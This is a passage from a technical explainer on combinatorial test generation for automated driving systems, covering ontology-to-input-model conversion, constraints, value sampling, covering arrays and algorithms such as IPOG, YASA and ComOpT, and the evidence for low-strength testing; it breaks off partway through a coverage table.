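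For inheritance, suppose the ontology had a concept "road user" with the sub-concepts "pedestrian" and "cyclist". A pedestrian can be hidden or visible and a child or an adult, which makes four descriptions. If a cyclist can only be hidden or visible, that adds two more. Because a road user is never both a pedestrian and a cyclist, "road user" becomes a single variable with six values.

Composition is harder because the number of parts can vary. An input model has a fixed number of variables, so the algorithm makes m copies of the part and lets any of them be empty. If the ontology allows any number of vehicles, someone has to choose m, and if they choose three, no test will contain a fourth vehicle.

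### Two ways to move up the ontology

In the 2018 version, the algorithm builds a test suite for each lower concept and then uses the complete tests as values one level up. Wotawa demonstrates this on an ontology of written text. A sentence has one or two words from a list of three, followed by a full stop or a question mark. Each variable can also be empty, which gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, and a suite of strength 2 needs 15 of them. A text has one or two sentences, so it gets two variables with 16 values each, the 15 sentences and the empty value ε, which gives 256 combinations, or 255 without the empty text. Since there are only two variables, covering every pair of values means running all 255, so the method does not reduce the number of tests at this level.

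The method is only practical for shallow ontologies because the number of tests can grow very quickly with depth. If a leaf has n values and every level above it has two copies of the level below, each step up can square the number of tests, to n², n⁴, n⁸ and so on. Three values at the bottom can become 6,561 tests three levels up, even before counting empty values.

*Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions* (Li, Tao and Wotawa, 2020) presented two conversion algorithms and compared them on ontologies of different sizes. Wotawa's lecture refers to this paper for a better algorithm than the nested one. Delaying the combining improves on nesting. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) outlines the algorithm used in that study, onto2ctim, which collects variables, values and constraints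 as it moves up the ontology. At the root, this produces one flat input model, which a test generator processes once.

In the nested version of the five-variable example, strength 2 produces four complete descriptions of Environment, two of Road and four of Pedestrian. Each environment description must then be combined with each pedestrian description, which takes at least 16 tests, half of the test space. Six tests are enough to cover all pairs of values in the flat model.

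Both versions cover every pair of attribute values. The nested one also covers many combinations of four values, such as a rainy night with a hidden child, but only where the four attributes belong to two concepts. It does not guarantee the combination of night, curve and child. If the modeller had attached all five attributes directly to Scenario, the ontology would have described the same traffic, but the nested version would have needed 6 tests instead of 16, the same number as the other version.

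### Optional participants and NULL values

A flat model needs its own way of leaving things out. Suppose that a second pedestrian may cross the road in the example. The composition of Scenario and Pedestrian now has a minimum of one and a maximum of two, so the input model gets a variable for the number of pedestrians and a second copy of visibility and age. The copies have a third value, NULL, for a pedestrian who does not exist. Two constraints tie them to the number:

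number = 1 ⇒ visibility₂ = NULL ∧ age₂ = NULL

number = 2 ⇒ visibility₂ ≠ NULL ∧ age₂ ≠ NULL

Six variables now have two values each and two have three, which gives 2⁶ × 3² = 576 combinations. Only 160 are valid: the original 32 with one pedestrian, and 32 × 4 = 128 with two.

Without the second constraint, 160 more combinations would count as valid. Of these, 32 set the number of pedestrians to two but describe only one. The other 128 include a pedestrian who is only partly described, such as a child with no value for whether they are hidden or visible. A simulator would either reject such a test or fill the gap with a default, possibly without anyone noticing.

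Some duplicates remain even with both constraints. If the two pedestrians are interchangeable, a scenario with a hidden child as pedestrian 1 and a visible adult as pedestrian 2 is the same as the one with the two swapped. Counting each pair once leaves 80 of the 128 scenarios. The modeller can remove the duplicates with another constraint, or avoid them by giving the pedestrians different roles. In the model by Klück and colleagues, pedestrian 1 comes from the right and may be behind parked cars, while pedestrian 2 comes from the left and has to cross the oncoming lane first.

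Klück and colleagues built that model to test automatic emergency braking. They took three situations with another car ahead and four with a pedestrian from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Their ontology has only four concepts: the scenario as a whole, the tested vehicle, other vehicles and pedestrians. They replaced all inheritance with composition to keep the input model small. A scenario can have one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. Each pedestrian has seven variables, including start speed, target speed, position and direction. When there is only one pedestrian, a generated constraint sets the second pedestrian's seven variables to NULL. Other constraints prevent vehicles or pedestrians from starting in the same place. A braking model in Wotawa's lecture, also based on the Euro NCAP protocols, has 39 variables and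 42 constraints.

### Constraints from physics, road design and manoeuvres

NULL constraints follow mechanically from the structure of the ontology, but other constraints require knowledge of roads and driving. In *From Functional to Logical Scenarios*, Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues (2019) started with a motorway scenario that an ontology had produced in keywords, such as "car" and "follow". They added the parameters that a simulator needs and recorded how these depend on each other.

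Some dependencies hold within one object. For example, the length of a crest in a road depends on its radius and the slopes on either side. For a crest of radius R between slopes s₁ and s₂, the tangent length, which is half the length of the rounded section, is about R × |s₁ − s₂| / 2. With a radius of 10,000 m, a change from 2% uphill to 2% downhill requires a tangent length of 200 m. If radius, slopes and length were separate variables, most combinations would describe impossible roads, so it is better to calculate the length from the radius and slopes.

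Other dependencies link two objects. A vehicle can approach another from behind only if it is faster. Connected stretches of lane must have the same width. Menzel and colleagues also recorded the relative positions of objects in a graph, with the objects as nodes and their positions relative to each other as edges.

These examples exclude combinations for different reasons. Two lanes of different widths at the same joint are an error in the road description. A slower vehicle behind a faster one is ordinary traffic, and the constraint removes it only because it does not fit the label "approach". In a general model of motorway driving, the same constraint would remove real situations. Menzel and colleagues warn that engineers must select constraints carefully, so that they exclude only irrelevant scenarios. This is hard to check, since excluded scenarios never appear in test results.

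### Choosing values from a continuous range

Speeds and distances pose another problem because each can take infinitely many values. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), a short formal description stands for a huge number of possible manoeuvres on a rural road, and a later sampling step chooses the exact positions and speeds. A combinatorial input model instead needs a short list of values for each from the start.

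The textbook method is to divide the range into equivalence classes, which Zipfl and colleagues describe as ranges of input within which the system's behaviour does not change. If the behaviour is indeed constant within each class, one value per class is enough. Testers can also use the values at the edges of each class, since faults often occur where the behaviour is supposed to change.

The pedestrian who steps out 15 to 60 m ahead of the car is a good test of these methods. Under the braking formula in the EU regulation, a car at 50 km/h has to avoid the collision if the distance is above 19.5 m, which divides the range into two classes. At 60 km/h the limit is 27.3 m. At 30 km/h it is 7.9 m, so the whole range falls into one class. The distance classes therefore depend on the speed, but a simple input model has a single list of distances for all speeds.

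There is a deeper problem. The formula determines what the car is required to do, and equivalence classes depend on what the car actually does. Suppose that, at 50 km/h, the system under test has a fault that makes it brake too late when the pedestrian appears between 21 and 23 m ahead. The common methods would deal with this range as follows:

| Method | Distances in the tests | Does it find the fault? |
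|---|---|---|
| One value per equivalence class | 17 and 40 m | No |
| Boundary values | 15, 19, 20 and 60 m | No |
| Equal steps | 15, 30, 45 and 60 m | No |
| Sub-ranges | A new value from 15–30, 30–45 or 45–60 m each time | In 13% of the draws from 15–30 m |
| Random draws | Any value from 15 to 60 m | In 4% of the draws |
| Draws from a measured distribution | Values as frequent as in recorded traffic | Depends on how often 21 to 23 m occurs |

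Finer steps would eventually hit the faulty range, but each additional value multiplies the number of possible combinations. Sub-ranges avoid this growth because the algorithm combines the three sub-ranges as if they were three values, and the exact distance for each test is drawn at random. If ten tests at 50 km/h use the sub-range from 15 to 30 m, the chance that at least one hits the fault is 1 − (13/15)¹⁰, or about 76%. With a fixed value, the chance is either 100% or, as here, zero, however many tests use that value.

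The drawback is that two suites from the same model will differ, and one may find a fault that the other misses, so a single run of the generator provides little evidence in an experiment. Testers also have to save the drawn values to repeat a failure.

Measured distributions make the tests more realistic, but they favour common values, which are usually the easy ones. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that testers can also sample against a distribution, which would favour rare values.

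Some methods use several of these techniques in turn. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one that uses combinatorial testing to pick intervals, then draws random values within them, often from real-world distributions. K-means clustering then groups the draws to find representative hazardous scenarios, and the centre of each group becomes a final test. This last step is questionable because the centre is an average, and the average of several hazardous scenarios need not be hazardous. If a system fails when a pedestrian appears at 18 m and at 26 m, it could still pass a test at 22 m. Before discarding the original draws, testers should run the centres to check that they are also hazardous.

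### Semi-concrete scenarios

Birkemeyer and colleagues separate discrete choices from continuous ones by using semi-concrete scenarios, which have one value for each discrete parameter but keep the whole range for each continuous one. In the notation of *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a logical scenario consists of pairs (ψᵢ, [aᵢ, bᵢ]) and a concrete one of pairs (ψᵢ, xᵢ), where xᵢ is a value of parameter ψᵢ between aᵢ and bᵢ. A semi-concrete scenario contains both kinds of pair.

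One semi-concrete scenario in the example is (night, rain, curve, hidden, child) with a car speed of 30 to 60 km/h and a distance of 15 to 60 m. There are 32 such scenarios. An algorithm first selects a subset that covers the discrete choices well, and a sampler then looks for suitable speeds and distances within each selected scenario. The sampler can draw values at random or search for those that bring the car closer to a collision. The combinations serve the first demand of ISO 21448, broad coverage, and the sampling can serve the second, finding hazardous scenarios.

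They implemented the idea as a feature model for adaptive cruise control, with 31 continuous parameters. The sampler can draw from each parameter's full range, or the model can split each range into three sub-ranges, 93 in total, which the algorithm includes in the combinations. Covering all pairs took 30 semi-concrete scenarios with full ranges and 80 with sub-ranges. The extra 50 ensure coverage of pairs such as low speed and heavy rain, which might not occur together when sampling from full ranges. Their experiments suggest that sampling exposes faults at least as well as fixed values do.

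They object to fixed values mainly because the right value for one parameter depends on the others. Their example is a speed that represents its class on a straight road but not on a sharp turn.

The reason is that tyres have limited grip, which the car has to share between cornering and braking. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the grip allows a total acceleration of about 4.9 m/s². Following a bend of radius r at speed v uses v²/r of this. Suppose an expert has divided the car's speed into three classes and chosen 55 km/h to represent the class from 50 to 60 km/h. That is a sensible choice on a straight road, because all of the grip is available for braking and the stopping distance rises smoothly across the class.

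In a bend with a radius of 50 m, cornering at 55 km/h requires a lateral acceleration of 4.7 m/s². Braking acts at right angles to this, so of the 4.9 m/s² available, √(4.9² − 4.7²), or roughly 1.5 m/s², is initially left for braking. Above 56.4 km/h the car cannot follow the bend, with or without a pedestrian. The class therefore contains two different kinds of behaviour, and a test at 55 km/h shows only one. A speed drawn at random from the class would exceed the limit about 36% of the time. For the class from 30 to 40 km/h, the bend makes hardly any difference.

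The modeller could instead create one speed variable for straight roads and another for bends, and assign NULL to whichever does not apply. This works for a single exception, but the limit also changes with the radius of the bend and the wetness of the road. Listing speeds separately for each combination would bring back the combinatorial explosion that the input model was supposed to prevent.

### From an abstract test to an OpenSCENARIO file

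A simulator cannot run a row of the test suite such as "night, rain, curve, hidden, child", so a converter in the Graz tool chain turns each row into an OpenSCENARIO file. OpenSCENARIO is the name of two languages. According to *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), the XML version suits well-defined, concrete scenarios that a simulator can execute directly. The other version, a domain-specific language (DSL), describes what should happen, and the simulation software determines how. Klück and colleagues, like Wotawa, use the XML version, so their converter has to specify every detail.

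The road itself goes into a separate file in another format, OpenDRIVE. For the example, the converter would have to produce something like this:

| Value | Entry | File |
|---|---|---|
| night | A time of day | OpenSCENARIO |
| rain | An amount of precipitation and a lower friction factor for the road | OpenSCENARIO |
| curve | A road section with a given radius | OpenDRIVE |
| hidden | A parked vehicle between the tested car and the pedestrian | OpenSCENARIO |
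| child | A pedestrian model with the size and walking speed of a child | OpenSCENARIO |

The crossing itself becomes an event with a trigger, such as "when the car is 25 m away, start walking".

Each line contains decisions that are not in the input model. If the converter translates "rain" into falling drops but leaves out the change in friction, the test checks the camera but not the brakes. Wotawa shows a test that ends in a crash on a wet road but not on a dry one, so this omission could hide a real failure. "Hidden" is harder to translate because it depends on two other objects. An ordinary parked car hides a small child completely but may leave an adult's head in view, so the converter needs a van to make "hidden" and "adult" true together. None of the seven Euro NCAP situations would reveal this problem, because the only pedestrian who appears from behind an obstruction is a child.

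Menzel and colleagues checked such a translation. Their program gives each parameter a valid default value and writes the constraints to an additional file, so that a test generator can vary the values without making the scenario invalid. They inspected five roads that together used the whole road vocabulary, and drove a virtual vehicle along them. For the traffic, they first compared six files with the formal specification of OpenSCENARIO. This comparison finds missing elements but not wrong manoeuvres, so they also ran scenarios and checked whether every vehicle started in the right place, carried out its manoeuvre at the right time and finished where it should. More than 10,000 scenarios were available, too many to check by hand, so they picked 30 to exercise different parts of the program. All 30 ran correctly.

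But the simulator controlled every vehicle in those runs. With a real driving system in the loop, that system controls one of the vehicles, and Menzel and colleagues expect this could lead to unwanted sequences of events. In the example, the system may slow to 35 km/h for the wet curve, long before the pedestrian moves. The trigger still fires at 25 m, and the car stops easily. This is good driving, but the dangerous encounter at 50 km/h never takes place. RoadLogic, which starts from the DSL, monitors each simulation to check that it complies with the abstract scenario. Without such a check, testers may record a combination as tested when it never occurred in the simulation.

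## Selecting scenarios with covering arrays

A simulator that takes one minute per test can run all 32 scenarios of the five-variable model in about half an hour. A model with 30 variables of two values each has more than a billion scenarios. A covering array is a far smaller table of tests that contains every combination of values of any two variables, or of any three or four if the tester wants more certainty.

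### Strength and the six-test suite

The number of variables in these combinations is the strength of the array, t. *A Semi-Random Construction of Small Covering Arrays* (2017) formally defines a covering array of strength t as a table in which, for any t columns, every possible combination of values appears in at least one row. The table has N rows and k columns, and its entries come from a set of v values, so any t columns have v^t possible combinations. In testing, each row is a test and each column is a variable. The smallest N for which such a table exists is the covering array number, CAN(t, k, v).

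There are C(k, t) = k! / (t! (k − t)!) ways to pick t variables out of k, and v^t ways to give them values. The number of t-way combinations is therefore

C(k, t) · v^t

The five-variable model has 10 · 4 = 40 pairs of values to cover at strength 2 and 10 · 8 = 80 triples at strength 3. Each test contains one combination for every group of variables, so a single test covers 10 of the 40 pairs.

Six tests are enough for all 40. In the code, 1 stands for the harder value, in the order night, rain, curve, hidden, child:

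| Test | Code | Light | Weather | Road | Pedestrian | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000 | day | dry | straight | visible | adult |
| 2 | 10011 | night | dry | straight | hidden | child |
| 3 | 11001 | night | rain | straight | visible | child |
| 4 | 11100 | night | rain | curve | visible | adult |
| 5 | 01110 | day | rain | curve | hidden | adult |
| 6 | 00111 | day | dry | curve | hidden | child |

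The tests cover all four combinations of light and age, for example. An adult by day appears in tests 1 and 5, a child at night in tests 2 and 3, an adult at night in test 4 and a child by day in test 6. The other nine pairs of columns also contain all four combinations.

A suite of strength t needs at least v^t tests, because any t variables have v^t combinations of values and each test contains only one of them. For pairs of two-valued variables, the bound is four tests. Three variables reach this bound with the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110, in which each pair of variables takes every combination of values exactly once. A table with this balance is called an orthogonal array. Covering arrays allow combinations to repeat, so they exist for many more numbers of variables and values. For five two-valued variables, the smallest array that covers all pairs has six tests.

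### How the number of tests grows

The modeller could add five more variables, for a total of ten, without adding a test. In the table above, every column has a 0 in test 1 and exactly three 1s in the other five tests, and no two columns have their 1s in the same places. Any two columns share a 1 in at least one test, because two groups of three tests out of five must overlap. This covers the combination 1, 1. Each column also has a 1 where the other has a 0, which covers 1, 0 and 0, 1, and test 1 covers 0, 0. There are C(5, 3) = 10 different columns of this kind. The same construction covers all pairs for 126 variables with ten tests.

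Why growth is slow in general follows from a short argument about random tests. If N tests take all their values at random, a particular t-way combination is missing from all of them with probability (1 − v^−t)^N. The expected number of missing combinations is then

C(k, t) · v^t · (1 − v^−t)^N

Once this value is below 1, at least one table of N tests must contain every t-way combination of values. This is guaranteed when N exceeds v^t · ln(C(k, t) · v^t), a bound that grows logarithmically with k when t and v are fixed. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) confirms that the minimum N also grows logarithmically with k, with a constant of about v^t.

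Covering arrays can be much smaller than this argument guarantees. A panel of 34 on-off switches has 17 billion possible settings. For strength 3, the argument guarantees that an array of 87 tests exists, but Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report one with 33 in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) improves the guarantee with a two-stage method in which random rows cover most combinations and extra rows cover the rest. For strengths above 2, *A Semi-Random Construction of Small Covering Arrays* notes that a considerable gap remains between the best upper and lower bounds.

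Strength is much more expensive than extra variables. Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, generated suites for ten variables with five values each. The last column assumes one minute per test on a single simulator:

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Lower bound | Tests | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 | 48 | 48 minutes |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 | 308 | 5 hours |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 | 1,843 | 31 hours |
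| 5 | 787,500 | 3,125 | 10,119 | 7 days |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 | 50,920 | 35 days |

At strength 4, increasing the number of variables from ten to fifteen raised the number of tests by only 35%, to 2,497, while increasing the number of values per variable from five to ten raised it almost sixteenfold, to 28,985.

If variables have different numbers of values, the ones with the most values set the lower bound on the number of tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe an access control program with eight times of day, seven weekdays and three yes-or-no variables, for which strength 2 takes 8 · 7 = 56 tests. Likewise, a model that gives speed and distance ten values each needs at least 100 tests. Kuhn and colleagues recommend staying below eight to ten values per variable.

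A covering array contains each combination at least once, which may not be enough if a test draws exact speeds or distances from a sub-range. An array with a higher index λ contains each combination at least λ times, so each one gets several draws.

### Building a suite one variable at a time

IPOG, the algorithm by Lei and colleagues, starts with a complete suite for the first t variables and then adds the remaining variables one by one. For each new variable, it first extends each existing test with the value that covers the most missing combinations (horizontal growth). It then adds new tests for any combinations still missing (vertical growth).

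On the five-variable model with strength 2, choosing 0 whenever both values are equally good, the suite grows like this:

| Test | Light and weather | + road | + visibility | + age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 000 | 0000 | 00000 |
| 2 | 01 | 011 | 0111 | 01111 |
| 3 | 10 | 101 | 1010 | 10101 |
| 4 | 11 | 110 | 1101 | 11010 |
| 5 | | | –1–0 | –1100 |
| 6 | | | –0–1 | –0011 |

The first two variables need four tests, one for each combination of their values. IPOG then adds a road value to each test, and these four tests cover every pair. Test 2, for example, starts as day and rain. Test 1 already pairs day with a straight road, so a straight road would add only one new pair to test 2, while a curve adds two, so IPOG picks the curve.

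Four tests are not enough once visibility is added. After horizontal growth, they still lack a visible pedestrian in the rain and a hidden one in dry conditions. No single test can contain both pairs, so IPOG adds a test for each. It leaves light and road open in these tests, as the dashes indicate. When IPOG adds age, the first four tests miss only an adult on a curve and a child on a straight road, and tests 5 and 6 can cover these pairs by filling their open road entries.

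The result also has six tests, but they differ from those in the suite above. The last two tests don't yet have a value for the light, which the tester can fill in at random or use to cover some triples.

IPOG is greedy and never changes a value it has chosen, so it can produce more tests than necessary. One of Lei and colleagues' examples, an aircraft collision-avoidance module, has twelve variables, each with two to ten values. IPOG produced 100 tests at strength 2 and 400 at strength 3, matching the lower bounds. At strength 6, it produced 10,919 tests against a lower bound of 7,200, although the true minimum may be higher.

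Some variants of the algorithm produce smaller test suites but take longer to run. In *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (2018), the variant IPOG-F produced smaller suites on average, but took over an hour for three programs that IPOG handled in under two minutes. The extra time may be worthwhile for driving tests, because a smaller suite uses less simulator time in every later run.

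### Handling constraints

If the ODD excludes rain at night, tests 3 and 4 of the six-test suite are invalid. Deleting them would remove the only test with rain on a straight road and the only one with a curve at night, so the generator has to apply the constraints while it builds the suite.

It is harder to tell whether an unfinished test can still become valid than to check a finished one, because constraints can jointly exclude a combination that none of them excludes alone. *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (Tsuchiya, 2019) gives the example of a printer with three paper sizes, three feeds and three paper types. B4 paper must use the bypass feed, and the bypass feed must not take thick paper. Together these rules make thick B4 paper impossible, although neither rule mentions both properties. A generator that checked the rules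 separately would keep trying to cover that combination.

The version of IPOG with constraints makes this check at every stage. It drops impossible combinations from the list before it starts covering the rest. In horizontal growth, it considers only values that leave a valid way to complete the test, and in vertical growth it checks each change to an open entry. The NULL values for absent pedestrians need no special treatment, because a scenario that has only one pedestrian but describes a second as a child fails the check.

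Ruling out combinations can either reduce or increase the number of tests. In an example by Kuhn and colleagues, a constraint reduced the suite from ten tests to nine. The printer's two rules eliminate 4 of its 27 pairs but raise the minimum from nine tests to ten. Each of the two paper trays must still appear with three paper types, which takes six tests. The bypass feed needs four more: B4 with normal paper, B4 with thin paper, and one test for each of the other sizes.

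Generators make so many of these checks that checking can take up most of their running time. They can call a logic solver each time or work out all minimal forbidden combinations in advance. Tsuchiya instead stores every valid test, finished or unfinished, in a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that ends in "valid" or "invalid". Each check then follows one path through the graph. On 62 test problems, this was usually faster than the alternatives.

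### Sampling feature models with YASA

Feature models can have thousands of features tied together by rules, so they need a different kind of generator. One such generator is YASA, short for "yet another sampling algorithm", which comes from *YASA* (2020). Krieter, the paper's first author, explains the algorithm in detail and measures its speed in his dissertation, *Efficient Interactive and Automated Product-Line Configuration* (2022).

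YASA works through the combinations, whereas IPOG adds one variable at a time. Each feature is either selected or not, so n features have 2^t · C(n, t) t-way combinations, some of which the feature model rules out. For each valid combination, YASA looks for a partly filled configuration that can take it without breaking a rule. If there is none, it starts a new configuration. Once it has covered every combination, it fills the remaining gaps with any valid choices. It can also delete configurations that contribute little and cover their combinations again, repeating this as many times as the user specifies. This often shrinks the suite but takes longer.

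YASA can start from an existing set of configurations and add only those needed to cover the remaining combinations. A tester could use this to keep a reconstructed accident in the suite, or to update an old suite after the model changes. The user can also restrict the combinations to a subset of features, though Krieter warns that this risks missing interactions nobody anticipated.

Combinations of features are counted differently from combinations of values. Two variables with three values each have 9 pairs of values. A feature model would represent them as two groups of three features, with exactly one feature selected in each group. This gives 54 valid pairs, because unselected features also count, as in "not rain and not a curve". A suite that covers all 9 value pairs also covers all 54 feature pairs, but an incomplete suite gets different scores on the two measures. A single test covers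 1 of the 9 value pairs (11%) and 15 of the 54 feature pairs (28%).

Finding the smallest possible suite is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but a lower bound on its size limits how far an algorithm's result can be from the minimum. *How Low Can We Go?* (Krupke, Perk and colleagues, 2025) searches for a large set of combinations, no two of which fit into the same configuration. Each combination needs its own test, so the size of the set is a lower bound. Without constraints, such a set has at most 2^t members. In the five-variable example, each pair of values occurs in a quarter of all scenarios, so at most four pairs can exclude each other, and the bound is 4 although the minimum is 6. With constraints, more combinations exclude each other and the bound can be much higher.

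Krupke and colleagues' algorithm, SampLNS, repeatedly removes some configurations from a suite and computes the smallest set that covers what the removal left uncovered. On 47 small and medium-sized configurable systems, it found smaller suites than earlier methods in 85% of cases and proved that its suite was the smallest possible in 63%. They tested software configurations, not scenarios, but the mathematical problem is the same.

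### Choosing the best next test with ComOpT

*ComOpT* builds a suite one complete test at a time, and each time looks for the test that adds the most coverage. It does so with integer programming, which maximises a linear expression under linear conditions, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A standard way to write the problem uses two kinds of variable, each either 0 or 1. Let x(i, a) be 1 if the new test gives variable i the value a, and let y(c) be 1 if the test contains c, a combination that no earlier test contains. The program is then:

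maximise Σ y(c) over all uncovered combinations c

subject to Σ x(i, a) = 1 over all values a, for each variable i,

and y(c) ≤ x(i, a) for each value a of a variable i in c

The first condition gives every variable exactly one value. The second counts a combination as covered only if the test contains all of the combination's values. Constraints are added as further inequalities, such as x(road, straight) + x(action, left turn) ≤ 1, which rules out a left turn on a straight road.

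This left-turn rule comes from *ComOpT*, whose small example has three kinds of weather, two road shapes and three actions of the tested car. Of the 21 pairs of values, 20 are possible. The first test, driving straight on a straight road in the sun, covers three of them. The solver then proposes a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, which covers three more. Not every later test can cover three new pairs, because the nine pairs of weather and action require nine tests, and nine tests with three new pairs each would cover 27 pairs, more than the 20 possible.

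Returns also diminish in the five-variable model. The first two tests would be opposites, such as 00000 and 11111, and would cover 20 of the 40 pairs. No third test could add more than six. Taking the best next test every time achieves most of the coverage early, which helps if the budget may run out, but it does not guarantee the smallest finished suite.

*ComOpT* also has to find a place on the simulator's map for each scenario. It recognises a T-junction, for example, by three roads that meet at angles of about 180, 90 and 90 degrees. If it finds no suitable place, it can add a constraint that blocks the scenario. This is practical, but the blocked combinations no longer count as missing, so a suite can reach full coverage even when the map has no place for some scenarios.

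### Higher strength for some variables

A tester worried about hidden children at night may want to cover every combination of light, visibility and age, but only pairs of values for everything else. ACTS, NIST's free test generator, supports such mixed strengths.

In the five-variable model, the mixed suite needs eight tests, one for each combination of the three chosen variables. These tests also cover the remaining pairs if the weather is rain when exactly one of "night" and "hidden" applies, and the road is a curve when exactly one of "night" and "child" applies. Strength 3 throughout would take at least ten tests, because the night tests and the day tests would each have to cover all pairs of the other four variables, which takes five tests.

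The savings can be far larger in big models. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* notes that some families of variable-strength arrays grow even more slowly than the logarithm of the number of variables. But someone has to know in advance which variables need to be tested together. The eight tests above never include a child on a curve at night, because the rule that sets the road's shape always makes it straight when a child appears at night.

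### Covering orders of events

An ordinary covering array does not represent the order of events. Suppose a scenario has four events: the car ahead brakes, a pedestrian steps out, a traffic light turns red and a cyclist pulls out. These events can happen in 24 orders, and a driving system may fail in only some of them.

A sequence covering array of strength t is a set of orders in which any t events occur in every possible sequence, with or without other events in between. For pairs, two tests are always enough: list the events in any order, then reverse it. For three of the four events there are also 24 possible sequences, and Kuhn and colleagues cover them with six tests:

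adbc, bacd, bdca, cabd, cdba, dacb

Each test contains four of the sequences, so every sequence occurs exactly once. For example, the sequence in which the light turns red, the car ahead brakes, and then the cyclist pulls out (c, a, d) occurs only in cabd. For ten events, 14 tests cover all 720 three-event sequences, whereas testing every complete order would take more than 3.6 million tests. To build larger arrays, Kuhn and colleagues generate many candidate orders, keep the one that contains the most sequences not yet covered, and repeat.

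Constraints are common here as well, since some events must precede others. Kuhn and colleagues describe a system in which testers start a laptop, open an application, run a scan and connect five devices. A ready-made array had 12 tests, but six of them ran the scan before the application was open. The testers swapped steps and split some tests into several valid ones, which brought the total to 19 tests.

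A tester can combine orders with other conditions by treating the order as one more variable. If that variable has the six orders above as its values, the five-variable model would need 12 tests to cover all pairs.

The more serious limitation for driving is that the order of events leaves out the time between them. A pedestrian who steps out half a second after the car ahead brakes creates a different problem from one who steps out ten seconds after, but both produce the sequence a, b, so the intervals need their own variables.

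### The argument for low strength

A suite of strength 2 or 3 is affordable, but is it any good at finding failures? The usual argument for low strength has three premises:

- Failures need only a few interacting factors. If a failure occurs whenever t variables have particular values, a suite of strength t contains at least one test that triggers it.
- In studies of ordinary software, the number of factors was at most about six.
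- Driving systems resemble such software.

By definition, a covering array of strength t includes every combination of values for any t factors. It therefore exposes any failure that occurs whenever a particular combination of at most t factor values is present, provided that the factors are in the input model and the oracle notices the failure. If a hidden child in the rain causes a collision only at certain speeds, speed is another factor and counts toward t.

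The figure of six comes mainly from work at NIST. NIST names a 2004 paper by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, on faults in a large distributed database system, as the empirical justification for combinatorial testing. Kuhn and colleagues later put together results for six kinds of software. The table lists the percentage of failures triggered by at most the given number of variables:

| Software | 1 variable | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
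|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The pattern is fairly consistent, but it is a poor reason to stop at pairs. A strength-2 array would be guaranteed to trigger 97% of the failures in the medical devices but only 53% of those in the collision-avoidance software. Kuhn and colleagues recommend starting with pairs and raising the strength until a round finds no new failures, then perhaps trying one more level. This saves effort if failures become steadily rarer at each level, but testing could stop too early for a system whose failures all need four or five factors.

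Kuhn and colleagues call their data "not conclusive". Researchers deliberately put the errors in the collision-avoidance software. More importantly, the other data sets contain only failures that someone noticed. A failure that needs eight particular values at once would rarely occur, so its absence from the records is weak evidence that it does not exist.

Testing and use may also remove the simple failures first and leave the complicated ones. The NASA failures date from development, and 68% of them involved a single variable, compared with 17% for network security products already in use. But the figure was 66% for the medical devices, which were also in use, so the stage of development cannot be the whole explanation.

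Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures involve few variables because programs contain few complicated decisions. In avionics software, 74% of 7,685 conditions in "if" and "while" statements had one variable and 94% had at most two. Triggering a fault inside such a branch requires only the values that lead to the branch. Failures may tend to involve more variables than individual conditions do because nested branches add more variables.

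This explanation does not apply well to driving systems. As Tang and colleagues describe, deep neural networks usually detect the lanes and objects, and learned models often predict where other road users will go. Some designs use a single learned model for everything from sensor data to steering. A neural network adds up many weighted inputs instead of selecting a branch by testing two variables, so several small influences can together cause a failure that none of them would cause alone.

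Suppose each harder value in the five-variable model delays braking by 0.2 seconds. If the car can tolerate a delay of 0.5 seconds, any three harder values cause a collision, and five of the six tests expose the problem. If it can tolerate 0.7 seconds, a collision requires four. None of the six tests has more than three harder values, so the car passes them all, although it would fail in 6 of the 32 scenarios. With this slightly larger safety margin, a covering array needs strength 4 instead of 3 to guarantee finding the same fault.

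The number of factors also depends on the input model. "Hidden by a parked car" is one variable here, but a model with separate positions for the tested car, the parked car and the pedestrian would use three variables for the same situation. A limit of six factors found with one input model may therefore not hold for another.

The NIST pattern may well hold for the conventional code in a driving system's planners and controllers, and a neural network can also fail because of a single strong influence, such as a low sun. But none of the six data sets comes from a driving system, so someone has to test one to find out how many factors its failures require.

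## Measuring coverage of the modelled scenario space

A suite built to contain every pair of values also contains many larger combinations by accident, and a tester can count them. The result is the suite's t-way coverage:

t-way coverage = valid t-way combinations in the suite / all valid t-way combinations

Both numbers come from the input model, so a suite that includes no animals can still score 100% if the model has no variable for them.

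### Pairs and triples in the six-test suite

The six-test suite covers all 40 pairs of values in the five-variable model, but not all 80 triples. Each test contains ten triples, so six tests could contain at most 60. The suite contains 55, because five of the 60 are repeats, and its 3-way coverage is 55/80 = 68.75%. The table lists the gaps, with 1 for the harder value as before:

| Variables | Covered | Missing |
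|---|---|---|
| Light, weather, road | 6 of 8 | 010, 101 |
| Light, weather, visibility | 5 of 8 | 010, 100, 111 |
| Light, weather, age | 6 of 8 | 011, 100 |
| Light, road, visibility | 5 of 8 | 001, 010, 111 |
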